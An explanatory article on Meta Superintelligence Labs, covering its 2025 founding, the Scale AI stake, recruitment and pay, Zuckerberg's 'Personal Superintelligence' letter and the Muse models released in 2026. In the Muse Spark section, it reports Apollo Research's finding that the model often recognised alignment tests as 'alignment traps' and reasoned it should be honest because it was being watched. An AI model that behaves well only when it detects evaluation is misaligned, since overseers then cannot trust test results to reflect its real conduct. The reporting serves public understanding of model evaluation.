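# Meta Superintelligence Labs and Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence"

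## How Meta Superintelligence Labs was founded and staffed, April to July 2025

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence division of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. The division includes Meta's AI research, models and products. Its aim is "personal superintelligence for everyone", Zuckerberg's phrase for each person having a very capable AI that knows them and works towards their goals.

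The idea of superintelligence dates to about 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good expected each generation of these machines to design a better one, in an "intelligence explosion". This process, in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors, is now called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its usual meaning of an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. Zuckerberg similarly defined it for investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way".

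Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Work on that problem is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the intended goals, though people disagree about whose intentions should count. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. When a company releases a model with open weights, it publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta did this with its Llama models and usually calls it "open source".

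### Llama 4, Behemoth and three failed approaches

Meta released its AI model Llama 4 in April 2025, after several delays. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) cites people close to the matter who blamed the delays on weak results on technical benchmarks and a worry that the model would trail OpenAI's. Fortune reported that Llama 4 fell short of expectations and that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation in a public ranking, where users vote between two models' answers, but had released a different version. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all did. Key Llama researchers had left for competitors.

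Meta did not release Behemoth, the largest model of the family, that spring. Crouse (2025) reported in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* that the model has 288 billion active parameters (those it uses at any one step). Meta designed it as a teacher for smaller models. The company had planned the release for April, then moved it to June, and in May the Wall Street Journal reported a new date of "fall or later". Nusca (2025) pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to any date, so the delays were to internal plans. According to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, the delay came because engineers were struggling to improve the model much, and staff doubted that the gain over earlier versions justified a release. These accounts all rely on the one Journal article and its unnamed sources. Zuckerberg has since confirmed the general picture, but not the details.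 Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that in October 2026 Zuckerberg recalled that the company had been unhappy with where Llama 4 was taking it.

Meta also looked at buying companies that already employed the people it wanted. Earlier in 2025 it tried to acquire Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which investors had reportedly valued at $32 billion in April. Sutskever turned down both the takeover and a job at Meta, according to unnamed sources quoted by OODA Loop. Zuckerberg also held talks about buying Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Perplexity, an AI search company. Those talks failed because of disagreements over price and strategy, according to press reports.

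### The Scale AI deal

Scale AI pays a large number of contractors to label the data that other companies use to train their models. Its customers included Google and OpenAI as well as Meta. Alexandr Wang, its co-founder and chief executive, was 28 when the deal closed.

Zuckerberg and Wang told the story of their partnership in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Stripe's co-founder John Collison. As Witman retells it, Zuckerberg began asking for advice in April 2025, soon after the lukewarm response to Llama 4. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that the call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", meaning that a lab needs few people, provided they are very good, and its second was a willingness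 to start from scratch. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) described the result as "a complete talent reboot".

This founding story deserves some caution because it was told eighteen months later, with a successful product to promote. However, *Why Meta is Betting Nearly $15 Billion on Alexandr Wang* (Huang, 2025) supports it, reporting at the time that Zuckerberg was increasingly seeking Wang's advice on Meta's AI problems.

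Wang says he also made a commercial argument to Zuckerberg before the Scale deal. In an interview published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (*Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕*, 2026), he divided life into things people have to do and things they want to do. He argued that very capable AI would take over much of what people have to do. Meta's apps were already where people pursued what they want to do (friends, hobbies, interests), so Meta stood to gain more than most companies. Huxiu gives five to six weeks from the first call to the deal. Counting back from the 12 June announcement would put that call in early May, slightly later than the April date in the podcast version but roughly consistent with it.

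Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). According to one press account, Zuckerberg had been willing to invest $5 billion and Wang had countered with $20 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta paid in cash and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. A Scale spokesperson confirmed that the shares carry no votes (OODA Loop, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*). Wang left for Meta, and Scale's chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, became interim chief executive.

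Meta's accounts confirm that it acquired little formal control over Scale. In its report for the quarter ending in June, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment and stated that it does not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. An investor with 49% of the votes would normally be presumed to have such influence and would have to report its share of Scale's profits and losses.

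Antitrust law is the most likely reason Meta bought a 49% stake without votes when it could perhaps have afforded the whole company. Regulators find it harder to block a deal that is not structured as an acquisition, as Fortune (2025) noted a few days before the announcement. Microsoft had already used this method to bring in Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection, as had Amazon to hire from Adept and Google to rehire Noam Shazeer from Character.AI. US law also requires advance notice to regulators for large purchases of voting shares, and Meta was buying none. Meta had particular reason to be careful because the trial in which the Federal Trade Commission sought to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp had ended on 27 May, sixteen days before the announcement, and the court had not yet ruled. This explanation is an inference from the law and the timing.

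Buying only part of Scale also made business sense, because Scale depended on Meta's competitors as customers and a full takeover would have frightened them off. The partial deal did much of that damage anyway. In September, Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) described a round of layoffs in July and reports that big partners were pulling back. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege insisted that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get "no preferential access". If he is right, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a non-voting financial stake and on hiring Wang.

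After Sutskever refused Meta's offer to buy Safe Superintelligence, Zuckerberg pursued his next two senior hires, the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Nat Friedman, who had run the software platform GitHub. Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025) reported that Meta was also expected to take a stake in NFDG, an investment fund the two men had founded together. The fund's holdings included Perplexity, one of the companies Zuckerberg had failed to buy.

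### The memo of 30 June

In his memo, which Fortune published in full, Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of the whole division as chief AI officer. Friedman was to "partner" with Wang and head AI products and applied research. Gross does not appear in the memo; he joined in July.

Meta Superintelligence Labs brought together three existing groups: the "foundations" team, which built the Llama models; the AI product staff; and FAIR, the research group that Meta, then Facebook, had set up in 2013 and that had long worked at some distance from products. Zuckerberg also created a new lab for the next generation of models, led by Wang and later named TBD Lab, and placed the new recruits there. In the memo, he promised two more Llama versions, 4.1 and 4.2, and said the new lab would start "in parallel" and reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

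Two features of the arrangement were obviously risky. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, observed that Wang is not a computer scientist and might not be well received by Meta's many AI researchers with doctorates, some of whom had already left. The memo also doesn't mention Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director and Meta's best-known scientist.

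Zuckerberg then listed eleven recruits. Some of the terms need explaining. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, post-training is the later phase that shapes its behaviour, and inference is running the finished model.

| Researcher | Came from | Work that Zuckerberg credited (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models |
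| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode, o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI, earlier Google | GPT-4o image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3, o4-mini; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI, earlier Google | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3 |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gemini pre-training; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
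| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind, earlier Waymo | Gemini post-training, coding and reasoning |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic, earlier Meta | Inference |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, earlier Google | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya |

Seven of the eleven recruits came from OpenAI. Eight of the eleven (all the OpenAI recruits except Chang, plus Rae and Sun) had worked on reasoning models, a kind of model Meta had not yet released. By the end of July, Zhao was the new lab's chief scientist.

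### Offers, refusals and pay

Meta itself named those people in writing, but their pay is much less certain. The well-known $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering many of his staff signing bonuses of that size, and even more in yearly compensation. Fortune credited Altman when it cited bonuses of "up to $100 million", and Goldman called the offers "rumored". Altman had an interest in the figure, since it made staff who stayed at OpenAI look loyal and those who left look greedy. The New York Times later reported that packages offered to people at OpenAI and Google ranged from $1 million to $100 million.

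Altman had also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, "at least so far". On 28 June Bloomberg reported that four OpenAI researchers had joined Wang's team, and Fortune (2025) judged Altman at least partly wrong. Two days later the memo brought the number to seven. Whether they were among OpenAI's "best" depends on what Altman meant, but they include a co-creator of ChatGPT.

The largest reported package for a named recruit went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left a doctorate at the University of Washington, worked on the Molmo chatbot at the Allen Institute for AI and co-founded a small start-up called Vercept. Deitke reportedly declined a first offer of $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him in person and doubled the offer to about $250 million over four years, which Deitke accepted. These figures come from press reports, not from a contract or filing.

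Such totals include more than salary. A package for a senior researcher at a listed technology company usually combines a salary, a cash signing bonus and restricted stock units, which make up most of the value. Each unit is a promise of one share at a later date. The shares "vest", or pass to the employee, in instalments, commonly over four years, and only if the employee is still there. Some grants also depend on performance targets, and employers often reclaim a signing bonus from someone who leaves early. Employees therefore receive the full headline figure only if they stay to the end and the share price holds. Spread evenly, $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. A person who left after one year would keep roughly a quarter, and if Meta's shares fell by a third, so would the value of any stock still to come.

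Meta recorded $8.98 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2025 and had about 75,900 employees at the end of June, which works out at around $118,000 per employee for the half-year. Deitke's reported yearly average is about 260 times the annual equivalent, but well below the offers Altman described, which were more than $100 million a year on top of a bonus of the same size. The reported cases support the claim that Meta made enormous offers to a few people, but not Altman's account of a standard bid to "a lot of" his staff.

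Money did not persuade everyone. Sutskever refused to sell his company or join Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that other researchers hesitated because they doubted Meta's AI work, were unsure how the reorganisation would turn out, or thought the new strategy conflicted with that of LeCun, who has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. One person thought Zuckerberg's message was a hoax and did not reply for days.

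Zuckerberg pitched Meta to recruits largely on compute, the processing capacity for training and running models. In a July interview with The Information, he implied that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than companies such as OpenAI, which sometimes ran short of chips. On the July earnings call, he promised access to Prometheus, a cluster of more than one gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) due in 2026. The word "superintelligence" was also part of the appeal. On the morning of the call, he published the letter setting out his vision of "personal superintelligence".

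OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the departures to someone "breaking into our home" and spoke of theft, Goldman reported. OpenAI said it had begun to recalibrate pay and devise "creative" retention packages. Meta's offers thus raised the cost of researchers who stayed, although OpenAI's statement included no figures for its counter-offers.

Zuckerberg argued to The Information that high pay for the best researchers was still small next to Meta's investment in data centres. This is clearly true of a single package. The yearly average of Deitke's is less than 0.1% of the $66 billion to $72 billion that Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2025. Zuckerberg also had a reason for concentrating the money on a few people. He told investors on a call that hundreds or thousands of engineers can usefully work on Instagram's ranking system at once, but that frontier research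 needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". The hiring as a whole, though, was large enough to affect Meta's cost forecasts. On the same call, chief financial officer Susan Li said employee compensation would be the second-largest driver of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because Meta would be paying the AI staff it hired in 2025 for a full year.

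## The "Personal Superintelligence" letter and the word as a brand

Zuckerberg published his letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, on the morning of 30 July 2025, along with a video on Instagram. The investor call followed that afternoon, after the stock market closed. The letter is 616 words of plain black text on a white page. Zuckerberg signed it "Mark", but Wang recalled in an interview published by Huxiu that he, Friedman and other colleagues took part in writing the memo on personal superintelligence. Wang dated the ideas to June 2025, so he may have been thinking partly of the staff memo of 30 June, but his description fits the letter better.

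### The argument step by step

Zuckerberg begins the letter by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He calls the improvement slow "but undeniable" and concludes that superintelligence is "now in sight". He doesn't describe the glimpses in the letter, but he gave one example on a call with Meta's investors. Teams inside the company had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that help improve the Facebook algorithm, the software that chooses what users see. He said this was happening "in low volume" and doubted that it had done much for the quarter's earnings. This was the strongest evidence he shared, and it falls well short of recursive self-improvement, because the agents were improving Facebook's feed and not Llama itself.

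Zuckerberg made a better case on the call for why self-improvement matters. He argued that a system that learns only from people will struggle to become fundamentally smarter than them, so it will need some way to improve itself. That is a good reason to do the research, but it gives little indication of how soon the research will succeed. For timing, he relied on the record so far, in which the most aggressive assumptions about AI progress had been the most accurate. He expected superintelligence to reshape Meta's systems within "a few years".

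Zuckerberg then says it is an open question what people should direct superintelligence towards. He writes that 200 years ago, 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology freed most of them to spend time on science, health, and "creativity, culture, relationships, and enjoying life". He expects superintelligence to continue this trend. He thinks the biggest change in people's lives will probably come from everyone having a superintelligence of their own that helps them reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends.

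He then turns to products, predicting that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". He expects the most useful AI to know its user deeply, and glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears to become "our primary computing devices". He says the rest of the decade will probably determine whether superintelligence gives individuals more power or becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He concludes that Meta has the resources to build the infrastructure and can reach billions of people.

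The farming comparison is the weakest part of the argument. When machines took over farm work, people moved to jobs that machines could not do. If AI surpasses people in every way, there may be few such jobs left. People would still have friends and hobbies, but they would also need an income, and Zuckerberg does not say where it would come from. The argument also does not require glasses, which Meta already sold. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* (Jackson, 2025) noted that Meta had recently invested $3.5 billion in the owner of Ray-Ban and Oakley.

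### A strong meaning and a weak one

Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence in the letter, as Nick Heer complained in *The Vagueness and Vagaries of ‘Personal Superintelligence’* on the blog Pixel Envy. Hours later he gave investors the strong definition, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, but on the same call he spoke of "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it".

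Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025), a report on the June memo, gives its own definition of superintelligence as systems that complete tasks "as well as or even better than humans". This is a far lower standard than Bostrom's, because a system could meet it by matching an ordinary office worker.

If Zuckerberg meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, billions of people would each direct an AI more capable than the world's best virologists, hackers and propagandists. About 3.4 billion people used Meta's apps every day at the time. If one in a million of them wanted to do serious harm, that would be 3,400 people. Ordinary users would also have conflicting goals, for example in a lawsuit or an election, and someone would have to decide which requests the AI refuses. The plan also assumes that the AI would reliably do what its user wants. Ensuring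 this is the alignment problem, which is unsolved.

Zuckerberg covers all of this in two sentences, writing that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta must therefore work rigorously to reduce the risks and be "careful about what we choose to open source". The two sentences total 26 words, while his sentence on glasses has 32. A short public letter isn't the place for a full safety plan, and he raised the concerns again on the call when an analyst asked about open source, but he named no particular risk either time.

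Zuckerberg may instead have meant a very good assistant that knows its user. Most of his examples fit this meaning, since helping someone be a better friend does not take an intellect beyond every living scientist. Later statements fit it too. Wang now says the memo sketched much of what became the Muse agent, and in an August 2026 essay Zuckerberg described personal superintelligence as an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" (Osmonbekov, 2026). The brief treatment of safety looks more reasonable on this reading, and so does the plan, because Meta is good at getting products to billions of people. But then "superintelligence" is an inflated word for the product, and it is hard to see why the letter speaks of a new era for humanity.

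Zuckerberg could reply that the assistant comes first and the superintelligence later, and he probably believes this. He would still have to explain how the safeguards should change along the way, which the letter doesn't discuss. Heer thought the letter's language was vague enough to cover whatever Meta did next, from a unique virtual assistant to "animated stickers in chats".

### The rivals and the "dole"

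The sharpest passage in the letter is about competitors. Zuckerberg writes that others in the industry believe superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". He doesn't name anyone, but Hoffman (2025), in *Zuckerberg’s new manifesto reveals Meta’s shape-shifting strategy*, thought Zuckerberg was portraying rival executives as "dystopian autocrats".

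The phrase about valuable work probably comes from OpenAI. In *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes the company's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". He also quotes Zuckerberg telling The Information, earlier in July, that the other labs talked about "wanting to automate all of the economically productive work in society". Zuckerberg changed "most" to "all" and presented OpenAI's definition as a plan, though it described what AGI could do, not who should direct it.

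Altman's essays partly support the charge. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he expected AI to do most of the work people do now, and proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every adult citizen a yearly share. A critic could fairly call that a dole, though Altman presented it as ownership. The word "centrally" is harder to defend, because in *The Gentle Singularity*, published seven weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, Altman wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new things to do, which is close to Zuckerberg's story about farmers.

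Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits the description even less well. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about curing disease and reducing poverty. In it, Amodei considered a universal basic income but suspected it would be only a small part of the answer. He also argued that people find meaning mostly in relationships, not in economic labour, a view that would fit in Zuckerberg's letter. In May 2025 Amodei, whose company was building the technology, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

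Zuckerberg was right that his competitors expected AI to take over a lot of work and had thought about paying people afterwards. But judging by what they had published, he was wrong to suggest that they wanted central direction.

Zuckerberg's own plan would not prevent the outcome he warns about. An AI that can help anyone achieve their goals can also do office work, so employers could use it to replace workers. Analysts at the research firm Forrester made a related point the same day in *Meta* (2025), calling his vision "optimistic, not realistic" because companies were already replacing people and saw AI above all as a way to become more efficient. Dave Lee was blunter in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. He wrote that Zuckerberg could easily say his AI wouldn't replace jobs because no companies were coming to him for that.

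The idea of putting power "in people's hands" also has a problem. Unless Meta published the model weights, a step the letter now treats with caution, each user would be directing a system that runs in Meta's data centres under Meta's rules.

### How "superintelligence" became a name

The word "superintelligence" first appeared in a corporate team's name as a warning. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, short for "superintelligence alignment", and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

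A month later Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose name referred to both the goal and its danger. By March 2025 it had about 20 employees, no revenue and a valuation of $30 billion. Sutskever's reputation explains much of that price, but the company showed that investors would back a start-up whose only planned product was superintelligence. Others used the word for narrower aims. Harmonic, a start-up that Sequoia Capital featured on its podcast, described its mission as "mathematical superintelligence".

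"AGI" was meanwhile becoming awkward to use because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, had made the term a legal matter. Siegler explains that OpenAI could withhold new technology from Microsoft only after OpenAI's board had decided that the company had reached both AGI and "sufficient AGI", meaning a model able to earn investors more than $100 billion. Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had reached sufficient AGI, but could contest the AGI decision only by suing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of an AGI moment as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman began to speak more often of superintelligence.

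Zuckerberg took up the word "superintelligence" after Llama 4 disappointed. Siegler observed that he had shown little interest in "AGI" before, and adding "personal" let him present Meta as entering a different race rather than joining the same one late. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, called superintelligence "just a rebrand" of AGI. AGI usually means matching human abilities and superintelligence means going well beyond them, but many writers used the terms interchangeably. Meta was behind on AGI, so it had an obvious reason to talk about the more distant goal.

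Within days of Zuckerberg's interview with The Information, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI, was also using the word, talking about "humanist superintelligence". Siegler suspected a legal motive, because the OpenAI contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and a different word might help it get around that restriction. This can't be the full explanation, because the companies removed the restriction in October 2025, and a week later *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) still used the word in setting out the aims of Microsoft's new superintelligence team. By 2026 there was also a start-up called Physical Superintelligence, which, according to the podcast episode *The AI CEO Arrives*, is trying to "solve all of physics".

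### What recruits and investors made of it

The day before the letter was published, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab and that none had accepted. One offer was reportedly worth over $1 billion across several years. Meta disputed the details. In *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Siegler argued that the letter was partly a response to such refusals, since many researchers were not inspired by the idea of building AI for "an advertising-driven company".

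Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found Zuckerberg's mission "strangely small" compared with those of other AI leaders. She wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted to unlock the secrets of the universe, while Zuckerberg seemed to want people to make better Reels. She asked whether even the best-paid researchers need a mission that inspires them.

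The researchers have said little in public about why they joined or refused, and most of the testimony comes from their employers. Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta would move on to its "next flavor of the week". Amodei said Meta was trying to buy alignment with a company's mission, which he said money cannot buy. Both were trying to keep their own people. Wang had the opposite interest when he called it "unfair" to say that Meta's researchers had come only for the money, according to Business Insider. The show notes for his first interview as a Meta executive, Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, mention both "incredible pay packages" and Zuckerberg delivering soup to recruits.

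Zuckerberg's own explanation of why people joined is more useful, because he gave it to investors on the day he published the letter and did not credit the letter. He said people were excited to join because Meta had what it takes to build leading models and deliver them to billions of people, then immediately cited "unparalleled compute". The timing also suggests that the letter was not the main draw, since the eleven recruits in the June memo had accepted a month before he published it. He may have used the phrase "personal superintelligence" with them in private, but compute and pay were probably the stronger attractions.

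Investors had other reasons to be pleased that day. Meta reported that revenue had risen 22% to $47.5 billion, including $46.6 billion from advertising, and its shares rose as much as 12% in after-hours trading. Lee credited the advertising business with persuading investors to overlook rising costs. The share price rise is unlikely to have reflected expectations of early superintelligence sales, because Susan Li told investors on the call that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026.

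Three weeks later, in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) asked analysts what investors wanted from the new division. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group liked Meta because it depended less on research than on using AI to attract more daily users, which increased revenue. Mike Proulx of Forrester disagreed. He thought Meta was set on building the most powerful models, "period", and that superintelligence gave the lagging company a "North Star" to rally around.

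The word also gave investors a reason for spending that better advertising could not easily justify. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a 2026 blog post, described a superintelligence for every human being as a market "sized to justify any amount of spending". But that reasoning had limits. In July 2026 Zuckerberg again promised "personal superintelligence to everyone", in the Wall Street Journal. The next day Meta reported that quarterly expenses had risen 55%, partly because of legal charges and severance pay, and that free cash flow had fallen 91%, to $784 million (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). The shares fell about 4% after hours.

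### Marketing or a sincere goal

Om.co's *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo* (2025), by Om Malik, who has reported on the company since its early days, places the letter in a series of similar manifestos by Zuckerberg. He wrote earlier ones in 2012 on Facebook's social mission, 2017 on global community, 2019 on privacy and 2021 on the metaverse, the shared virtual world after which he renamed the company. Each came during competitive or political trouble and combined a grand historical comparison with a vague timetable. Malik judged about a quarter of the new letter to be real strategy, mainly the plans for devices and infrastructure, and called "superintelligence" a marketing phrase.

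Heer checked what became of some earlier promises. After the 2019 letter, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger, but it never added automatic post deletion to Facebook or Instagram. It brought digital collectibles to Instagram in 2022 as a building block of the metaverse and dropped them within a year.

Critics most often compare Zuckerberg's superintelligence plans to the metaverse, but the metaverse is poor evidence that he was insincere. Meta had lost around $60 billion on metaverse technology by the time of the letter, Jackson reported, and the division responsible lost another $4.53 billion that quarter. Companies don't spend that much to support a slogan, so Zuckerberg evidently believed in the metaverse. Most people still didn't want it, which is a reason to doubt his forecasts more than his motives. His spending on AI likewise shows that he wants Meta to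 have leading models and a personal agent for everyone. It does not show that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense was in sight in July 2025, and the one example he gave investors, of agents tuning the Facebook feed, was weak support for that claim.

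## What the labs produced, August 2025 to December 2026

### Reorganisation, job cuts and departures

In August 2025, within two months of MSL's creation, Wang broke up its foundations team and divided MSL into four groups. TBD Lab, led by Wang, trains the large models, and FAIR does longer-term research. Products and Applied Research, led by Friedman, turns the models into consumer products. MSL Infra runs the computing infrastructure that the other three depend on.

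Some recruits had already left. Wired reported that month that the researchers Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined from Google DeepMind in April, also resigned. These were a few people in a division of thousands, but anyone who leaves that early normally gives up nearly all of their stock, so the pay evidently wasn't enough to keep them.

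In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL, leaving around 3,000 people. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, where the expensive new recruits worked. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Zuckerberg had similarly argued to investors in July that frontier research groups should be kept small.

Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He said he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and said Wang, who had become his boss, had no research experience. He also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, and that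 the team had "fudged" its results a little by using different models for different tests. According to Fortune (2026), a former Meta executive had denied in April 2025 that the company trained the model on test questions. Both statements could be true, because they concern different kinds of manipulation.

Friedman still leads the product group. Daniel Gross moved to a new organisation called Meta Compute in January 2026, where he plans the company's long-term computing capacity and its deals with suppliers. Meta also kept hiring from rivals. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined in October 2025, two months after the Wall Street Journal reported that he had turned down an offer from Meta of as much as $1.5 billion.

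### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push. People could use the model in the Meta AI app and on its website, but only selected developers could build on it. It works with images as well as text and, unlike Llama 4, reasons before it answers.

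*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's new training method can match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta's researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating compute to performance, and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same level. This is Meta's own measurement, but if it is roughly right, starting from scratch improved the training method, not just the amount of hardware.

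Meta also trained the model to keep its reasoning short. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the company rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning. On some tests, such as the mathematics competition AIME, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens (fragments of words), after which its reasoning lengthened again and its results improved further. Token use matters to a company that serves billions of people because every token costs money.

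In April, Muse Spark entered the top five of the Intelligence Index, a large improvement on Llama 4. The index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), combines scores in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was still weak at coding and at long autonomous tasks, which a personal agent needs to do well.

Before the launch, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a nearly finished version of Muse Spark and found that it recognised evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Muse Spark frequently identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being tested. A model that does this may behave differently in real use, so good results on such tests are weaker evidence of good behaviour. Meta followed up and found early signs that this awareness affected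 behaviour on a small number of alignment tests. Meta decided this was no reason to hold back the release, because none of those tests concerned dangerous capabilities or tendencies relevant to the launch decision.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, along with a paid API for developers. Zuckerberg promoted the model's low cost. Fortune noted that the model trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer.

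Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months, on 2 September. It scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). But Meta had given the variant that earned this score only to partners, as a preview.

Meta launched its largest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. It trained them at Prometheus, the gigawatt data centre that Zuckerberg had promised investors in July 2025. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder, while Muse Wonder Full is only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) lists Muse Wonder at $4 per million input tokens. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's third-quarter results (Meta,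 2026). By that standard, Meta reached the frontier a little over 15 months after his June 2025 memo, in which he had aimed to get there in "the next year or so".

### How Meta compares with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

At launch, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index. Chen reported that this tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

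That ranking lasted about two weeks, until Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index on 27 October. Anthropic and OpenAI then took the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), published on 9 November, gives a score for the ordinary Muse Wonder. The table uses only the new index. Scores from the old one, including the 62 for Muse Spark 1.3, are not comparable.

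| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | not given |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
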